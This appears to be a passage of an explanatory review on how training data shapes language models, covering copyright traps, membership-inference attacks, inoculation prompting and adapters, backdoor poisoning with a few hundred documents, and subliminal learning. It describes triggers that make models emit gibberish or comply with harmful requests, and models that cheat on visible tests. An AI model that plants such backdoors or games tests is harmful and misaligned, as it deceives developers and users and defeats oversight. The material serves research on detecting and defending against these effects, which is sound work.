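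*Leave No TRACE* (2025) rewrites a whole data set so that its wording contains a hidden statistical pattern that only the holder of a secret key can test for. Tests on models fine-tuned on the rewritten data gave very small p-values, meaning the results would be extremely unlikely by chance. In 12 tests on models that hadn't trained on the data, the smallest p-value was 0.10, so none gave a false alarm at the usual threshold of 0.05.

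### Detection as evidence

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions rather than tests of the model. Because future defendants may admit less, Ertan, Böge and colleagues asked in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) whether membership tests would still work if a developer had paraphrased the disputed texts before training on them.

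They fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B with LoRA on five collections of text and applied eight membership tests. The average AUC was between 0.66 and 0.69 for models trained on the original texts and between 0.56 and 0.60 for models trained on paraphrases. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 when the developer also removed names, numbers and dates. Models trained on the paraphrases answered questions about the content roughly as well as models trained on the originals.

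When Ertan and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the tests still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after paraphrasing. They argue that this isn't reliable evidence, because a court would have to fix a threshold in advance, and paraphrasing shifts the scores unpredictably.

These tests looked for ordinary text, not text planted beforehand. Paraphrasing would probably destroy a trap that depends on exact wording. An invented fact might survive paraphrasing, since a faithful paraphrase would still place Heritage Pie in Argentina, but it probably wouldn't survive the removal of names. Ertan and colleagues didn't test either kind of trap.

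A test can also wrongly indicate that a developer trained on a text. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) counts close variants of a text as the text itself, then looks for poison that makes tests give the wrong answer. To create a false positive, the attack starts with a close variant and changes it until it no longer counts as one, while keeping its effect on the test. An author could publish such text, wait for a developer to collect it, and then claim that the developer had trained on the author's book. *Mosaic Memory* suggests this is possible because a text that isn't a copy of another can still share enough fragments with it to help a model memorize it.

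The reverse attack hides the presence of a text that was in the data, and can do so by replacing a single training text. In fine-tuning experiments, the poison made the tests wrong more often than right. Mangaokar and colleagues also proved a trade-off between a test's accuracy on clean data and its resistance to poison.

An owner who picks a planted fact at random from many alternatives can calculate how often a model would rank it above the others by chance. But if other websites have copied the owner's page, the owner can't tell from a positive result which site the developer took the text from.

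## Surprising text in language model training

In a language model, the argument about high-loss examples applies to each token separately, because each token is a prediction with its own loss and pull. Suppose a model reads a 100-token contract and gives 95 of the tokens a probability of 0.98 each and the other five, in an unusual clause, a probability of 0.01 each. The five tokens have a total pull of 4.95, and the other 95 have a total pull of 1.9. If all tokens have similar sensitivities, 5 percent of the document supplies 72 percent of its pull.

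This doesn't show in the document's average loss, which is only 0.25 per token. A few improbable tokens matter less when the rest of the text is less predictable. If the other 95 tokens each had a probability of 0.5, the unusual clause would supply only 9 percent of the pull.

Improbable tokens also change a model less if they follow no consistent pattern. For random digits, the best general prediction is a probability of 10 percent for each digit. Every digit in the text then has a loss of 2.3 and a pull of 0.9, but over many texts the pulls towards different digits cancel. The model therefore learns nothing from this part of the loss unless the same sequence of digits recurs often enough for it to memorize, as with copyright traps.

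### How one improbable word spills over

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how learning one odd text affects a model's answers about other things. They had a language model write 1,320 short texts, each with one of twelve keywords in its last sentence. The keywords were colours, places, jobs and foods. In one text, for example, joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. The texts ranged from true facts through invented stories to randomly shuffled words.

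Each text had its own training run on ordinary data, in which it took one of the eight places in 20 to 40 consecutive minibatches. Sun and colleagues then tested the model on unrelated sentences with the same theme, such as one about the typical colour of sand. After training on the vermilion text, the model sometimes described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. They call this priming and measure it as

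spillover = average over the test sentences of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

Spillover occurs when a model trained on a text starts using a keyword from it in unrelated contexts. "How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it" compared eight measurements made before training as predictors of spillover, including the text's length, readability and overall loss. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original context. Spillover occurred when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little above that level. The pattern held for the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, in both continued pretraining and instruction fine-tuning. Three presentations of a text, 20 minibatches apart, were enough to produce spillover.

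The pattern also appeared among the 110 texts that shared each keyword, for which the starting probabilities in the test sentences were the same. So it can't be due only to rare words getting high spillover scores because their starting probabilities were tiny.

The pull in a single step can't explain the threshold, because it hardly grows once a token's probability is below 0.1. But the pull lasts longer for a less probable word, because the word's log-odds have to rise further. To reach a probability of 0.9, the keyword's log-odds have to rise by 13.7 if its probability starts at 0.00001, but by only 4.4 if it starts at 0.1.

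Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that spillover is a by-product of the larger change to the model needed to memorize an improbable word. If so, spillover and memorization should increase together. Over the first five training steps, the two increased together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the researchers say they still don't understand the mechanism.

They found two ways to reduce spillover. The first is to rewrite the text so that related words lead up to the keyword. For example, a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion becomes a claim that they are a bright red-orange, or more accurately vermilion. This makes the keyword much more probable when the model reaches it. Sun and colleagues tried this on the four texts with the most spillover for each keyword. The second remedy lets training run normally and then undoes the largest 8 percent of the parameter changes.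 The table gives the median reduction in spillover:

| Remedy | PaLM-2 | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading up to the keyword | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Undoing the largest changes | 96% | About 70% | About 50% |

With both remedies, the model still learned the original text. Merely rewording the texts, or adding the consequences of their claims, reduced spillover less than leading up to the keyword did. This supports the idea that the keyword's low probability causes spillover, though the rewriting also changes the rest of the text. Like gradient clipping, the second remedy limits the largest effects, and Sun and colleagues suggest the two may be related. They discovered the second remedy by accident and can't yet explain why it works.

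### Making unwanted behaviour expected

A developer can also make a training answer less surprising by adding an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, while leaving the answer itself unchanged. The developer removes the instruction after training. If the instruction already makes the unwanted behaviour probable, training has little error left to correct, so the model should be less likely to adopt the behaviour in general. Two groups published this method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

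Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on solutions to maths problems written in all-caps Spanish. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model later answered 75 percent of new questions in all-caps English. When the instruction was to use capitals, it answered 96 percent in Spanish with normal capitalization. The 75 percent figure fell to 35 percent when the test prompt no longer asked for concise answers.

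They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes it harmful or deceptive in many other situations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this broader effect for three data sets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, including writing insecure code.

One experiment tested a defence against poisoning. The data consisted of 6,000 examples of insecure code with a trigger in the request and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present. The backdoor became much weaker when every training prompt described an assistant that is evil only if the request contains an unusual token. The developer doesn't have to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned, but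 does have to guess what kind of backdoor to describe. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on coding answers that all cheat by returning the exact value that a visible test expects. When the training prompts included an instruction to write code that passes only that test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems correctly than when it was trained without the instruction. Two of the four instructions made it better than it had been before training. The method also reduced reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers in maths, and hostility in replies to online posts.

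### Evidence that surprise is the reason

Tan and colleagues tracked the probabilities of ten short answers to a neutral prompt during training. When they had inoculated the model against Spanish, capitalized English answers soon became almost certain, while the probability of lower-case Spanish answers stopped rising early. This confirms which habit the model learned to use outside the training prompts, but doesn't explain why.

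Another experiment, by Tan and colleagues, tests the explanation more directly. They first taught a model to answer in German when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then trained it on more German answers. When the prompt for these answers was "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to answer in German as Bob too. When it was "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. The German answers were the same in both cases, but the model already gave them a higher probability after "You are Alice". In a similar experiment with capital letters, "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

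Wichers and colleagues suggest a formula for how much of a trait the model shows once the instruction is gone:

change in the trait ≈ k × (level in the training answers − level the untrained model shows when given the instruction)

The bracketed term is similar to a prediction error, and k measures how well the change carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the training answers score 80 out of 100 for rudeness and the untrained model scores 10. If k is 1, ordinary training raises the model's score by 70. If an instruction to be rude already brings the untrained model's score to 70, training with that instruction raises its score on prompts without the instruction by only 10. In 32 comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes.

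The formula also explains some failures. An instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy, which the researchers wanted to keep. Playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the instruction made both traits expected.

If surprise is the reason, the instructions that best bring out a behaviour before training should also best prevent the model from learning it. In four settings, the correlations between these two effects were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. The effects weren't related for Qwen-2-7B and coding, because none of the instructions made the model cheat before training, though they still worked. Wichers and colleagues think this is because the model hadn't learned to follow instructions. The instructions may have made cheating answers somewhat more probable without making them common enough to appear, but the model's behaviour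 alone can't confirm this.

Inoculation is sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". It also has side effects. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish reduced how often it used capitals. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when a user asked it to. Preliminary tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training.

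### When the instruction becomes a trigger

Another possible reason inoculation works is that the model learns the unwanted behaviour in full but links it to the instruction. The developer would then have planted a backdoor, and the behaviour would not show up in ordinary tests.

Clarke and colleagues found some evidence of this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of answers that cheat in small ways, each paired with an instruction to cheat, and honest answers paired with an ordinary prompt. When 20 percent of the mix was cheating answers, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 15.7 percent of the time with the instruction and 4.5 percent of the time with the ordinary prompt. Before fine-tuning, its rate with the instruction was 4.3 percent. The fine-tuned model's rates are the highest reached during training, not the final ones.

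In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by removing the instruction from training too. They first train one set of LoRA parameters, called an adapter, on separate data that show only the unwanted trait. They attach this adapter to the model, keep it fixed while they train a second adapter on the data of interest, and then discard the first. The first adapter makes the unwanted trait more probable during training, without any words in the prompt that distinguish training from use.

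Attaching the first adapter lowered the initial training loss in most of the nine setups tested, as it should if the surprise explanation is right. A random adapter of the same size did no better than ordinary training. An adapter for an unrelated trait helped, though less than the right one, so part of the benefit may come from the model linking what it learns to the adapter's presence.

Riché and colleagues tested three versions. The basic one suppresses unwanted traits strongly but also weakens the wanted ones. The other two have trainable gates that adjust how strongly the first adapter acts, which keeps more of the wanted traits but suppresses the unwanted ones less. On average, the adapters balanced these two goals better than inoculation prompts and three other methods, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how much better. Their advantage over prompts was clearer for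 behaviour that an instruction can't bring out, such as hate speech in a model trained to refuse it, or a cipher the model couldn't yet write.

The researchers looked for backdoors using prompts that resemble the inoculating instruction but don't ask for the trait, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". Models trained with inoculation prompts often showed the unwanted trait in response. The basic adapter caused no new backdoors in three setups. One gated version had some weak backdoors in one setup, and the other had clear ones in two, though these were much weaker than those from inoculation prompts. An automated search also found no new backdoors in the basic version or the first gated one, which Riché and colleagues call weak evidence that there are none.

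Together, these experiments test fairly directly whether surprise matters, because they keep the answers the same and change how likely the model rates them. The results support the argument that it does, but some of the apparent benefit of inoculation prompts comes from the model still learning a behaviour and showing it only when a trigger is present.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

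Developers train larger language models on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that this smaller share did not protect larger models.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) reports an experiment with 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked on models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent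 for the largest, which trained on about 260 billion tokens.

Poisoning during fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training that normally follows. In one test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

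One hypothesis is that high loss on rare patterns explains why the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant. However much clean text a model has trained on, that text doesn't teach it to predict gibberish after an unfamiliar trigger, so the first poisoned documents produce as high a loss in a large model as in a small one. This would explain why each poisoned document has a strong effect, but not why billions of clean tokens fail to cancel it. They probably fail because they don't contain the trigger and so hardly change what the model associates with it. With Nightshade, by contrast, clean pictures of dogs did counteract the poison, and the number of poisoned images needed grew with the number of clean ones.

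A document's total loss would be a poor measure of this attack's progress, because even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly can't predict random tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, its loss would still be about 12.2 per random token. The model learns to stop expecting sensible text after the trigger, and only the extra loss caused by that expectation disappears.

When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each minibatch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model may have to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. This would fit an optimizer such as Adam, which limits how far one step can move the parameters, however many poisoned examples contribute to it. The main experiment used random documents rather than a set chosen for its combined effect, so a careful attacker might need fewer than 250.

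### Clean data that make the poison work

Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference in their experiments, while Clarke and colleagues found that some poison hardly worked without clean data. The table gives the share of responses that showed the attacker's behaviour when the trigger was present. The first two rows are for Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small image classifier.

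| Poisoned examples | Behaviour | Poison without contrasting clean data | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a model told to answer in German | Answering in German | 0% | 72% |
| 600 outdated names of birds | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Classifying other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

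In the first experiment, the trigger was the name Michael in the request, and the clean data were 100,000 lists that the same model wrote for other users without the instruction about German. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and neither did mixing them with general instructions instead of clean lists. Removing the names from all the requests eliminated the effect.

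The poisoned lists have the same loss under the original model whether or not the developer later adds clean ones, so that loss can't explain why the result was 0 percent in one case and 72 percent in the other. The results differ because the name Michael becomes the best way to tell the two kinds of list apart when the data includes clean lists.

Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model in which the share of the trait that the trained model shows is

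share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q · n))

In this formula, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists changing the response to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The name is a small part of the prompt, so c is much larger than a. With illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and q at 1, 5,000 poisoned examples give a share of 3 percent on their own, 63 percent with 5,000 clean examples and 76 percent with 100,000. If q is 0, adding clean examples doesn't raise the share.

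This model does not explain all the results. With enough poisoned lists, Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer in German even without any clean data. The effect also weakened again when there was so much clean data that the average minibatch contained less than one poisoned example.

The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Souly and colleagues. Pretraining data always include a huge amount of text without the trigger, and Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data also contained one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. Their data therefore already had the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

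### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

The experiment with German is a variant of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A teacher model with some trait writes data that have no visible connection to that trait, and a student model trained on the data acquires it. The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Tan and colleagues reproduced it with GPT-4.1. They told the teacher to love owls and had it write roughly 30,000 lists of numbers. After training on the lists, the student named the owl as its favourite animal 25 percent of the time, up from 10 percent.

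At first sight, this contradicts the argument that surprising data change a model most, because the lists look harmless. But a person can't tell from a list's appearance how well a model predicts it. The student's average loss on the lists has two parts:

average loss = loss the teacher itself would have + gap between the teacher's and the student's predictions

The part of the student's loss that comes from randomness in the numbers may be large, but the updates it causes cancel out. Only the part that comes from the gap between the student's and teacher's predictions can teach the student something about the teacher. Even a small gap could matter if it recurs over many thousands of tokens and always pushes the student in a similar direction. Measuring how surprising the lists are in the relevant sense would require comparing the student's loss with the teacher's on each token. Without that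 comparison, subliminal learning isn't evidence for or against the argument.

If the student had exactly the same instruction as the teacher during training, its predictions would initially match the teacher's, and the pulls would cancel on average. In tests of inoculation by Tan and colleagues, instructions to love owls did prevent the student from acquiring the preference. An instruction to hate owls also prevented it, but an instruction to love birds didn't. They therefore suspect that the student learns to give more weight to the word "owl" rather than to like the animal.

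The choice of optimizer may matter as much as the size of the gap. When Clarke and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent, the student never answered in German. They also cite another group's finding that subliminal learning needs an optimizer that adapts its step sizes. AdamW rescales small gradients, so a slight error that is always in the same direction could change a model more than the loss would suggest.
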